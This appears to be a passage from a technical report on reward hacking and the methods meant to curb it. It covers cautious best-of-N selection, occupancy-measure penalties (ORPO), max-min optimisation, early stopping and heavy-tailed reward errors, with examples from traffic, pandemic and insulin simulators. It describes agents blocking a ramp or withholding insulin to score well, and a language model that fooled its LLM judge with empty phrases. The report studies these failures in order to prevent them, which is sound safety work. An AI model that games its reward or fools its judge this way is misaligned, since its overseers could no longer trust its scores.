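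Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-$N$ in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward is a weighted sum that depends on only $k$ directions in this space. The reward model gets this part exactly right but adds a weighted sum over the remaining directions, which is pure error. If the true reward has a standard deviation of $s$ and the error a standard deviation of $e$, the expected true reward of best-of-$N$ is

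$$\frac{s\,M_N}{\sqrt{1+e^2/s^2}},$$

where $M_N$, the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, is close to $\sqrt{2\log N}$ for large $N$. A perfect reward model would earn $s\,M_N$. If $e = s$, best-of-$N$ earns 71% of that, however large $N$ is.

The predictor trains only on answers within the $k$ good directions. Its weights for the other directions keep their random starting values, so its error grows the farther an answer extends into those directions. Subtracting enough of this error from the reward model's score cancels the overestimates. The cautious choice still falls short of the best available reward, but by an amount that does not grow with $N$. Since the best available reward keeps rising with $N$, the share of it that the cautious choice achieves approaches 100%.

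The theorem proves that caution does better than best-of-$N$, but the formula for best-of-$N$ also keeps rising with $N$, so the setting does not include the fall in accuracy that caution is meant to prevent. The theorem also assumes that the predictor trains only where the reward model is exactly right. In the experiments, the predictor trained on whatever the language model wrote, which could include answers that the reward model scores too highly. Finally, the proof uses a random target network, the version that did poorly on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues present the setting as a way to build intuition, not as a realistic model of language.

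### Staying close to the original model

Huang and colleagues restrict the whole distribution of answers instead of adjusting individual scores. Their method draws an answer with probability

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - b}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original language model and $b$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence from the original model. An answer's probability grows only in proportion to its reward above $b$, so rare answers stay fairly rare even if the system draws far more samples.

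In the earlier example, suppose the reward model gives wrong answers 0, correct answers 1 and overrated answers 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the method returns a correct answer 99.6% of the time and an overrated one 0.4% of the time, provided $N$ is large enough to approximate this distribution. If those rare overrated answers were instead brilliant and deserved their reward of 2, the method would still return one only 0.4% of the time, whereas choosing the highest-reward answer out of 4,096 would return one 98% of the time.

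This is why Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative, although Block is an author of both papers. They object that it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Caution should penalise a brilliant answer less if its features are easy to predict. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) make a similar complaint and adjust the degree of pessimism for each prompt, based on how the highest reward scores are distributed.

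Huang and colleagues often found only small gains. In one experiment, they used the same reward model that Yu and colleagues later used, but with a different language model. With 8,192 samples, best-of-$N$ lowered that language model's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to its ordinary answers, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With two stronger reward models, the methods performed about equally well. Huang and colleagues also picked the best $\beta$ for each case.

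A third approach penalises distance in feature space during reinforcement learning. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend their earlier reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a representation $s$. Training rewards InfoRM for keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalises it for keeping anything else. The extension subtracts a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance,

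$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-m)},$$

where $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the representations of answers from the original language model. A deviation counts for more in directions where ordinary answers vary little. If they have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 adds a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

Miao and colleagues also think the usual limits are too restrictive. They argue that a KL penalty blocks good answers along with bad ones because it acts on the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). In tests on an 8-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 as the judge, their penalty beat a KL penalty on 62.4% of prompts asking for help and lost on 16.8%. On prompts that test harmlessness, it won on 32.0% and lost on 26.0%.

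Miao and colleagues found that answers GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers in InfoRM's representation, but outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably indicate hacking. This matters for caution because it relies on an ordinary reward model's features. The finding does not directly conflict with Yu and colleagues' results, because they measured prediction error on reasoning questions and Miao and colleagues looked at general conversation. But good results on GSM8K do not guarantee that the same features would reveal flattery or overly cautious answers in a chatbot.

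### When the typical answer is wrong

Caution assumes that typical answers are good, or at least that the reward model scores them correctly. On BigBench-Hard, the most familiar of 512 answers was still wrong 78% of the time. To see how this can happen, add two answers to the earlier made-up example, again with $\lambda = 1$:

| Answer | Reward | Unfamiliarity | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
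| Plain and correct | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Long-winded and wrong | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Common mistake | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Correct by an unusual method | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

With the penalty, the common mistake replaces the long-winded answer in first place, and the unusual solution comes last. A stronger penalty would not help, because the mistake is just as familiar as the plain correct answer.

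Research on majority voting gives some indirect evidence of how often typical answers are wrong. It is indirect because voting returns the most common final answer, whereas caution compares an answer's features with those of answers to other questions. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the chance that voting finds the correct answer approaches zero as the number of samples grows. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered two small models' accuracy on 57% and 66% of 198 hard science problems, even though it slightly raised their average accuracy.

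Different models can also share a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Correct answers may be unusual. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each wrote 16 answers to each of 150 questions. When the majority answer was wrong, the correct answer was among the others 43% of the time. An accurate reward model could find many of these correct answers, but a strong preference for typical answers would tend to rule them out.

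Harmful behaviour can also be typical. If a language model habitually agrees with users' false beliefs, its predictor learns that agreement is normal. The flattering answer then gets little penalty, while a blunt correction may get a large one. Offline agents trained without a useful reward had the same weakness, since they behaved well only when their recordings favoured good behaviour. Yu and colleagues expect caution to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning questions.

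Designers could instead train the predictor on answers that people have checked and approved. Habitual flattery would then look unfamiliar if the reviewers had rejected it and the features could distinguish it from honest agreement. However, good answers unlike any in the approved set would also look unfamiliar.

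## Traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations where harmful behaviour scores well

In the short-cut example, a car scored extra points by driving through a crowded square, and CVaR did not discourage this. Pan and colleagues studied this kind of reward hacking in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulators to test a penalty on departing from ordinary behaviour, which did help.

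### Three simulators

In the traffic simulator, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can but slowing down when they get close to the car in front. The agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars, and observes the position and speed of each one and its immediate neighbours. The designers want short commutes, but the main term of the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Merging forces highway traffic to slow down, so an agent that maximises average speed stops its car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway keep up their speed, but the stopped car and the cars behind it never arrive.

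The pandemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day, the agent sees test results and tightens, relaxes or keeps the restrictions, which have five levels. The proxy reward counts infections and the severity of the restrictions, and the true reward also counts political cost. Pan and colleagues found that a larger agent tightened restrictions earlier than a smaller one, while few people were in intensive care. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest. Some public health officials would call this good policy, and it counts as harm here only because the true reward includes political cost.

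The third simulator extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for research on type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the agent uses the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses to choose the next dose. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. An agent that maximises this proxy lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

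Pan and colleagues had used the same simulator with the proxy and true reward reversed. Their proxy was health risk, and the true reward was cost to a patient who can't afford the best treatment. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Larger agents reduced the health risk further, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergencies it prevented.

Hacking became more common as agents became more capable. Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies across these simulators and an Atari game. With five of them, larger policy networks earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In the traffic simulator, cars controlled by small networks merged onto the highway, while those controlled by larger networks blocked the ramp. Finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy reward about the same. Designers who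 test only a weak agent may therefore not foresee what a stronger one will do.

### Why CVaR would not help

Blocking the ramp keeps the average speed high and probably steady, while a bad merge can cause a jam. If the speed does stay steady, blocking has the smaller CVaR deviation, like the cycle path in the roadworks example, and an agent that maximises CVaR would prefer it more strongly than a risk-neutral agent does.

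The other simulators probably behave similarly. Early restrictions prevent the worst outbreaks, so a more risk-averse agent might impose them sooner. Withholding insulin saves money every day, and a steady saving adds no bad outcomes for CVaR to weight more heavily. These are inferences from the identity for CVaR, since neither Pan and colleagues nor Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CVaR agent in these simulators.

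The prediction for insulin could change depending on how designers write the proxy. If it charged the agent $1,350 for each emergency visit, those visits would be among the worst outcomes, and CVaR would give them extra weight. But Pan and colleagues used the expected cost of hospital visits, which turns a rare, large charge into a small, regular one and so removes the tail before any risk measure is applied.

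In traffic, CVaR could help if it were applied instead to the speeds of individual cars. One stopped car among 20 lowers the average speed by only 5%, but it reduces the speed of the slowest 5% to zero. A proxy that gave extra weight to the slowest cars would penalise blocking the ramp. This would correct the proxy directly, but designers would think of it only if they already suspected that some cars might get stuck.

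Pan and colleagues suggest training against a distribution of rewards, as Brown and colleagues and Javed and colleagues did, but did not test this. The approach could work here only if at least some candidate rewards included commuting time or something close to it.

### A bound based on ordinary behaviour

Average speed is a sensible proxy when people drive normally, because faster traffic then means shorter commutes. This relation no longer holds when a car stops on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do.

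Laidlaw and colleagues make this precise. Let $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy, scaled so that the frequencies add up to one. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy reward and $R$ the true reward, with standard deviations $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ over the steps that the reference policy takes. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0.$$

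Here $J$ is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted. States that the reference policy never visits do not affect $r$, so the two rewards can differ by any amount in those states.

The correlation depends on the policy as well as on the rewards. Pan and colleagues compared the proxy and true returns of their own agents and found a negative correlation only in the merging task with average speed as its proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation step by step under human-like driving and found that it was positive.

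Their main theorem limits how much true reward an agent can lose by moving away from the reference policy:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the squared change in frequency divided by the reference policy's frequency.

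Suppose $r$ = 0.6 and the new policy raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the bound is (1 − 0.8) / 0.6, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.6) / 0.6 = −1.0, so the true reward may fall by as much as one standard deviation. The same proxy gain is therefore weaker evidence of a true gain when the agent has moved further from ordinary behaviour.

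Chi-squared divergence is especially sensitive to rare behaviour. Suppose human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the ramp and the agent spends 50%. Then $\chi^2$ is about 24, and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the human figure is 0.1% instead, $\chi^2$ rises roughly tenfold to 249, but the KL divergence rises only to 2.8. If humans never stop there, both are infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

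The theorem suggests maximising

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A better proxy needs a smaller penalty, with $\lambda$ falling from $0.8\tilde\sigma$ at $r = 0.6$ to $0.44\tilde\sigma$ at $r = 0.9$. This penalty depends on where the agent goes, whereas the CVaR deviation depends on how much its score varies. The constraint in offline learning lets an agent shift freely towards any behaviour in the recorded data, but this method penalises a shift towards rare behaviour even if the reference policy sometimes does it.

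Avoiding harm does not guarantee improvement. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves on both rewards but the bound is never above zero. Keeping the reference policy is the safest choice in that environment.

### Penalising actions is not enough

The usual KL penalty for language models compares the trained policy's actions with the reference policy's in each situation, but not how often each policy gets into that situation. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy. The small reductions add up, and the patient's glucose levels end up very different from those under the reference policy.

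Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. In an environment similar to the one in their proof, an agent starts in a good state and can move to a bad state that it can never leave. The reference policy makes this move with a probability of 1% per step and the new policy with 2%. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only about 0.004. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time in the good state falls from about a half to a third. If the proxy reward is higher in the bad state, the penalised score can rise while the true reward falls below the reference policy's. Other states can keep the overall correlation between the proxy and the true reward positive. The result covers KL, chi-squared and similar divergences between action probabilities, whatever weight the designers give them.

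Pan and colleagues had related difficulty detecting reward hacking by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one, so random guessing would achieve 50%. Detectors based on the average difference in actions achieved 53% and 55% on the blocked ramp, and 45% and 60% on the pandemic. A detector based on the range of differences within an episode achieved 71% on the ramp and 88% on the pandemic.

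The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that answers a single prompt, because the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ when models hold longer conversations or use tools.

### What the penalty achieved

The algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), cannot compute $\chi^2$ exactly in a large simulator, so it trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's steps from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output is used to estimate the ratio of how often the agent visits a state-action pair to how often the reference policy does. ORPO subtracts a multiple of this ratio from the proxy reward, updates the policy, and repeats.

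The reference policy for traffic imitates the simulated human driver. The one for insulin imitates a conventional controller that the simulator's designers tuned, and the one for the pandemic imitates a mix of hand-written and real government strategies. The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and insulin scores in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
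|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

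Without a penalty, agents did far worse than the reference policy in all three simulators. Penalising changes in actions prevented this, but gave no meaningful improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin simulators. Penalising changes in the occupancy measure did better in all three. In traffic and insulin, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%, or 21% with the best variant, which applied a KL penalty to states alone. A pandemic agent that ignores political cost and stays close to past government strategies has little opportunity to learn a much better one.

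These scores use the best penalty weight for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. In traffic, the best weight for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions was 0.00004. Halving it left the median at −1.35, but the standard deviation across training runs rose to 30, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. Halving it again gave a median of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. The formula for $\lambda$ errs towards a larger, safer weight here, since it would give 0.00004 only for a correlation of about 0.98.

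In an experiment with language models, a small reward model was the proxy and a much larger one supplied the true reward. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it slightly to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference policy's, the KL-trained models typically won about half of the comparisons, but one of the five won only 12%. The chi-squared models all won between 52% and 54%.

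### Planning for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published in April 2026, connects the ORPO penalty, which measures distance rather than risk, to risk aversion. Its max-min method chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over all reward functions whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the reference policy. The cautious robot in Lavaland uses the same idea with a different set of candidate rewards. The method also rescales every candidate to average zero under the reference policy, so it measures returns relative to ordinary behaviour, as the most successful version of that robot did.

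The worst case has a simple formula. Let $g$ be the policy's proxy gain in standard deviations. Then the true gain, also in standard deviations, is at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The paper derives this with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the true reward into two parts gives the same result. Under the reference policy, the standardised true reward equals $r$ times the standardised proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The change in how often the agent visits each state-action pair can be split in the same way. One part follows the proxy, produces the gain $g$ and accounts for $g^2$ of the divergence. The other part accounts for the remaining $\chi^2-g^2$, and in the worst case all of it shifts visits towards state-action pairs where the uncorrelated part of the reward is low.

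With $r$ = 0.6 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the two bounds are:

| Chi-squared divergence | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Max-min bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.60 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.79 |

When $\chi^2$ is 1, the agent has moved only in the direction of the proxy. There is no other movement that could reduce the true gain in the worst case, so the gain is exactly 0.60. The older bound is lower because it counts all movement as potentially harmful, including the movement that produced the gain.

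The paper compares max-min and ORPO on true reward. The reference scores differ somewhat from those in the earlier experiments, so scores can be compared only within each table. Insulin scores are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomato gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
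| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | – | – | – | – | 16.12 |

Neither method is clearly better by this measure. ORPO did better in the traffic simulation, in the gridworld and with the language model, while max-min did better in the pandemic simulation and slightly better in the insulin simulation. In the pandemic simulation, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under the definition that motivated ORPO. The ensemble of five reward models, which shared a pretrained model, did worse than both methods. But it averaged their scores, so this result is only weak evidence about ensembles that use a cautious rule.

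Max-min did much better than ORPO on the worst-case return, which it was designed to improve. In traffic, its worst case was −268 standard deviations, compared with about −19,600 for ORPO. In the pandemic simulation, the figures were −63 and about −5.3 million. The ORPO agents still visited situations that were very rare under the reference policy, partly because the discriminator had too little training to recognise them. Training the discriminator longer reduced this problem in traffic, but also lowered ORPO's true reward there from −666 to −799.

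Even the better worst-case figures are surprisingly poor. The reference policy's worst case is 0, because every candidate reward averages zero under it. Max-min's worst case was negative in all five environments, so its agents did worse than the reference policy on the objective they were trained to maximise. The formula may be right, but training may have fallen short of it because the divergence is hard to estimate, and large errors could push the agent in the wrong direction.

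### When the true reward uses other features

The set of all rewards correlated with the proxy includes many that no designer would want. The linear version of max-min narrows the set by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. In the traffic simulation, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. In the pandemic simulation, they are infections, the level of restrictions and how smoothly the restrictions change.

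Under the assumption that the proxy contains every relevant feature, the worst case rose above the reference policy's, to +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic. But the true rewards use other features. The traffic reward uses commuting time instead of speed, and the pandemic reward adds political cost. When the researchers recalculated the worst case with the true rewards' features, it fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic, so the guarantee had depended on that assumption.

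The linear agents still earned more true reward than the ordinary max-min agents in both simulators. The worst-case calculation considers every reward in the set, and the true reward in these experiments was more favourable than the worst one. An agent can therefore lose its guarantee and still perform well, though its designers could not know this without the true reward.

The worst-case weights can also help designers find mistakes. For the ORPO agent in the pandemic simulation, the worst-case reward put a weight of 0.95 on political cost, which the proxy ignored. Designers can use this weight to see which omission could do the most harm, but only if they include political cost in the list of possible features.

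### Stopping before the true reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead stop training early. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their experiments with small gridworlds, random environments and decision trees, optimising the proxy more strongly first raised and then lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases.

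They explain this geometrically. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. A policy's return depends on how far its occupancy measure lies in the reward's direction. Training on the proxy first moves this point straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. When the point reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

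If designers know an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle, they can stop training in time. The rule is to stop when the latest gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved in the space falls below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible value. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, for example, training stops when this rate falls below half its maximum.

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. It loses this much because training must stop as soon as further progress could hurt under even one reward within the angle, including when it would help under most of them.

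Karwowski and colleagues also derive a worst-case objective that can choose among all policies, not just those that training passes through. It rewards the part of the occupancy measure that points in the proxy's direction and subtracts $\tan\theta$ times the part at right angles to it. The max-min formula has the same shape. Dividing it by $r$ gives

$$g - \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2},$$

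and the fraction equals $\tan\theta$ if $r=\cos\theta$. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. The methods differ in how they measure distance. Max-min starts from the reference policy and charges more for behaviour that is rare under it, while the objective of Karwowski and colleagues uses no reference policy. Their experiments tested only the stopping rule.

### Unknown correlation and imperfect reference policies

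All these guarantees require a number that designers usually don't know, either the correlation or the angle. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if designers assume too small an angle, the result may be as bad as with unrestricted training. Max-min and ORPO have the same problem if designers overestimate $r$.

The max-min experiments show how much the choice of $r$ can matter. The researchers trained agents with nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9. In traffic, only the agents trained with 0.3 and 0.4 earned more true reward than the reference policy. In the gridworld the range was 0.2 to 0.6, and in the pandemic and insulin simulators it was 0.7 to 0.9. No single value beat the reference policy in all four environments. A low value wasn't always safe either. With $r$ = 0.1, the insulin agent scored −169.3 thousand, about twice as bad as the reference policy's −79.7 thousand, although stronger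 caution should in theory have kept it closer to that policy. This is another sign that the training was unreliable.

The researchers chose $r$ by the worst-case return, not the true reward, so a designer could do the same in practice. They also suggest estimating $r$ from a sample of steps whose true reward is judged by people. With 50 independent judgments and a sample correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.75. For a policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.5, the max-min bound is +0.28 at the top of that interval and −0.26 at the bottom, so 50 judgments would not settle whether the policy is safe. Designers might need many more, because consecutive steps in an episode are rarely independent.

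Laidlaw and colleagues offer another way to estimate the correlation for learned rewards. If the mean squared error on the reference policy's steps is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, $r$ is at least 0.9. Measuring that error also requires some true rewards, and a few very large errors can make the measurement misleading.

The reference policy matters as much as $r$, because the bounds only compare the new policy with it. A policy with a positive bound is close to optimal if the reference policy is, but may still be unacceptable if the reference policy is harmful. Designers also need enough examples of the reference policy's behaviour to tell what is rare. In the gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues got a good reference policy by training on the true reward and adding some random actions, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

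Increasing a harm that is already common incurs only a light penalty. Suppose the reference policy spends 10% of its steps on something harmful that the proxy ignores, and a new policy raises this to 20%. If nothing else changes, the chi-squared divergence is only 0.11. Raising the share from 0.1% to 10%, about the same increase in percentage points, gives a divergence of 9.8. An agent whose reference policy imitates human drivers is therefore unlikely to park on the ramp, but it may well tailgate somewhat more than they do if that raises the average speed.

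## Rare, very large errors in the reward

Chi-squared divergence rises much faster than KL divergence when an agent produces a rare output more often. The difference matters most when a rare output mistakenly gets an enormous proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely in that case.

### Light and heavy tails

Write the proxy return as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true return and $X$ is the error. Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability of a value above $x$. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

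$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t>0,$$

which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal distributions have light tails, and financial returns have heavy ones.

Kwa and colleagues prove a result for each case:

- **Heavy tails.** Suppose the proxy return is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Then for any target, however high, and any KL limit above zero, some policy beats the target and stays within the limit. If the true return is light-tailed, the true return of such policies approaches the reference policy's as their KL divergence shrinks to zero. This result does not require the error to be independent of the true return.
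- **Light tails.** Suppose the error and the true return are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true return has no upper limit. Then the expected true return of the optimal policy grows without limit as the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty goes to zero.

They call the first outcome, in which the proxy return is arbitrarily high and the true return is no better than before training, "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is too strong, because the agent has not become worse than the reference policy. It could become worse if the overrated outputs did unlimited harm, because the true return would then be heavy-tailed too.

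Independence matters in the second result because the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, which equals $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. If the true return $V$ and the error $X$ are independent, training shifts $V$ exactly as it would without the error. If both are also standard normal and $\beta = 0.5$, training raises the mean of each by 2, so half of the gain in the proxy is a gain in true return.

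Without independence, light tails are not enough. In an example from the paper, the true return is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true return lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher proxy returns then mostly selects for large errors, and the average true return stays bounded. (The paper gives its limit as 0. It should be 1, because a high threshold favours the top of that range.)

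El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether optimising the measure too hard is merely useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error and the goal are independent, and finds that the outcome also depends on how they are related. In one of its cases, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and optimisation drives the goal to zero. The goal falls faster in this case when the error has a lighter tail.

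### A jackpot at almost no KL cost

The proof of the first result constructs the policy explicitly. It picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of proxy returns above $t$ to $c/t$, scaling all of them by the same factor. It scales down everything else slightly to compensate. The expected proxy return rises by about $c$ or more, since the policy gets at least $t$ with probability $c/t$. For large $t$, the KL divergence is at most about

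$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With an exponential tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows in proportion to $t$, so the cost does not shrink. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero.

If the error in the proxy reward exceeds $M$ with probability $1/M^2$ under the reference policy, errors above one million have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to 0.001 adds at least 1,000 to the expected proxy return. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about $0.001 \times \log(10^9)$, or 0.02. The next table compares three ways to add 1,000 to the expected proxy return.

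| Error sought | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence | Square root of chi-squared | KL divergence with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the error exceeds $M$ with probability $e^{-M}$. Larger jackpots make the KL penalty smaller relative to the gain, but the square root of chi-squared does not shrink relative to the gain. A penalty of more than one point per unit of that square root would exceed the gain from each of the three policies.

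The chi-squared bound of Laidlaw and colleagues gives no guarantee when the probability falls as $1/M^2$ or more slowly, because the error's standard deviation is then infinite. If the probability falls as $1/M^{1.5}$, for example, a policy that seeks an error of one trillion with probability one in a billion again adds 1,000, but the square root of chi-squared is only 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying the KL penalty to the occupancy measure instead of to actions does not help either.

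The policy in the middle row would be hard to catch by testing. It matches the reference policy in 999 answers out of 1,000, so someone who read 100 answers would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. A billion answers from the reference policy would have only a 0.1% chance of including an error above one million. But training could find such a policy in stages, because errors above 1,000 occur about once in a million answers, and answers with larger errors may be similar to those.

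Kwa and colleagues also note that with an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy return and the divergence may both grow, so the true return could also rise. They are more worried about a fixed KL limit. Suppose rare, very large reward errors add 1,000 points to the expected proxy return, and better ordinary answers add 2. Giving up all the improvement in ordinary answers would lower the expected proxy return by 2 points, while making the errors 1% less frequent would lower it by 10. An agent constrained by the KL limit would therefore give up the improvement in ordinary answers first.

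A bounded reward prevents the problem. If designers cap the reward at 10, a jackpot with probability 0.001 adds at most 0.01 to the expected reward. But a cap can itself misspecify the reward. Very large gains and losses do occur in stock trading, and a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for their size.

### What aversion to low returns does

CVaR also removes the incentive to seek rare jackpots, because it leaves out the best outcomes. This argument is this report's own and follows from the definition of CVaR. Suppose that ordinary answers score 10 and a jackpot scores one million, again with a probability of one in a trillion under the reference policy.

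| Policy | Expected proxy return | CVaR at 5% | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Jackpot in 0.1% of answers | 1,010 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Jackpot in every answer | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 27.6 |

A risk-neutral agent gains 1,000 points from the rare jackpot, while an agent that maximises CVaR gains nothing from it. Very little caution is needed, since even CVaR at 99% leaves out the highest-scoring 1% of answers. Greenberg and colleagues treated it as a defect that the standard CVaR method ignores high returns, but this is useful when those returns are errors. Mead and colleagues instead cap returns, so a jackpot counts for no more than the cap.

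However, CVaR does not make the agent avoid rare outcomes whose reward is mistakenly very high. If those outcomes are harmful, the agent has no reason to prevent them. CVaR also magnifies the effect of rare errors that make the reward too low, such as a mistaken score of minus one million for a harmless policy.

Risk aversion also fails if the agent can trigger the error every time, because even the worst 5% of returns are then high and the CVaR deviation is zero. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case. During training, a language model's answers collapsed into short opening phrases with no reasoning, and the language model judging them consistently marked them as correct. The judge gave only 0 or 1, so the failure involved neither a heavy tail nor a large error.

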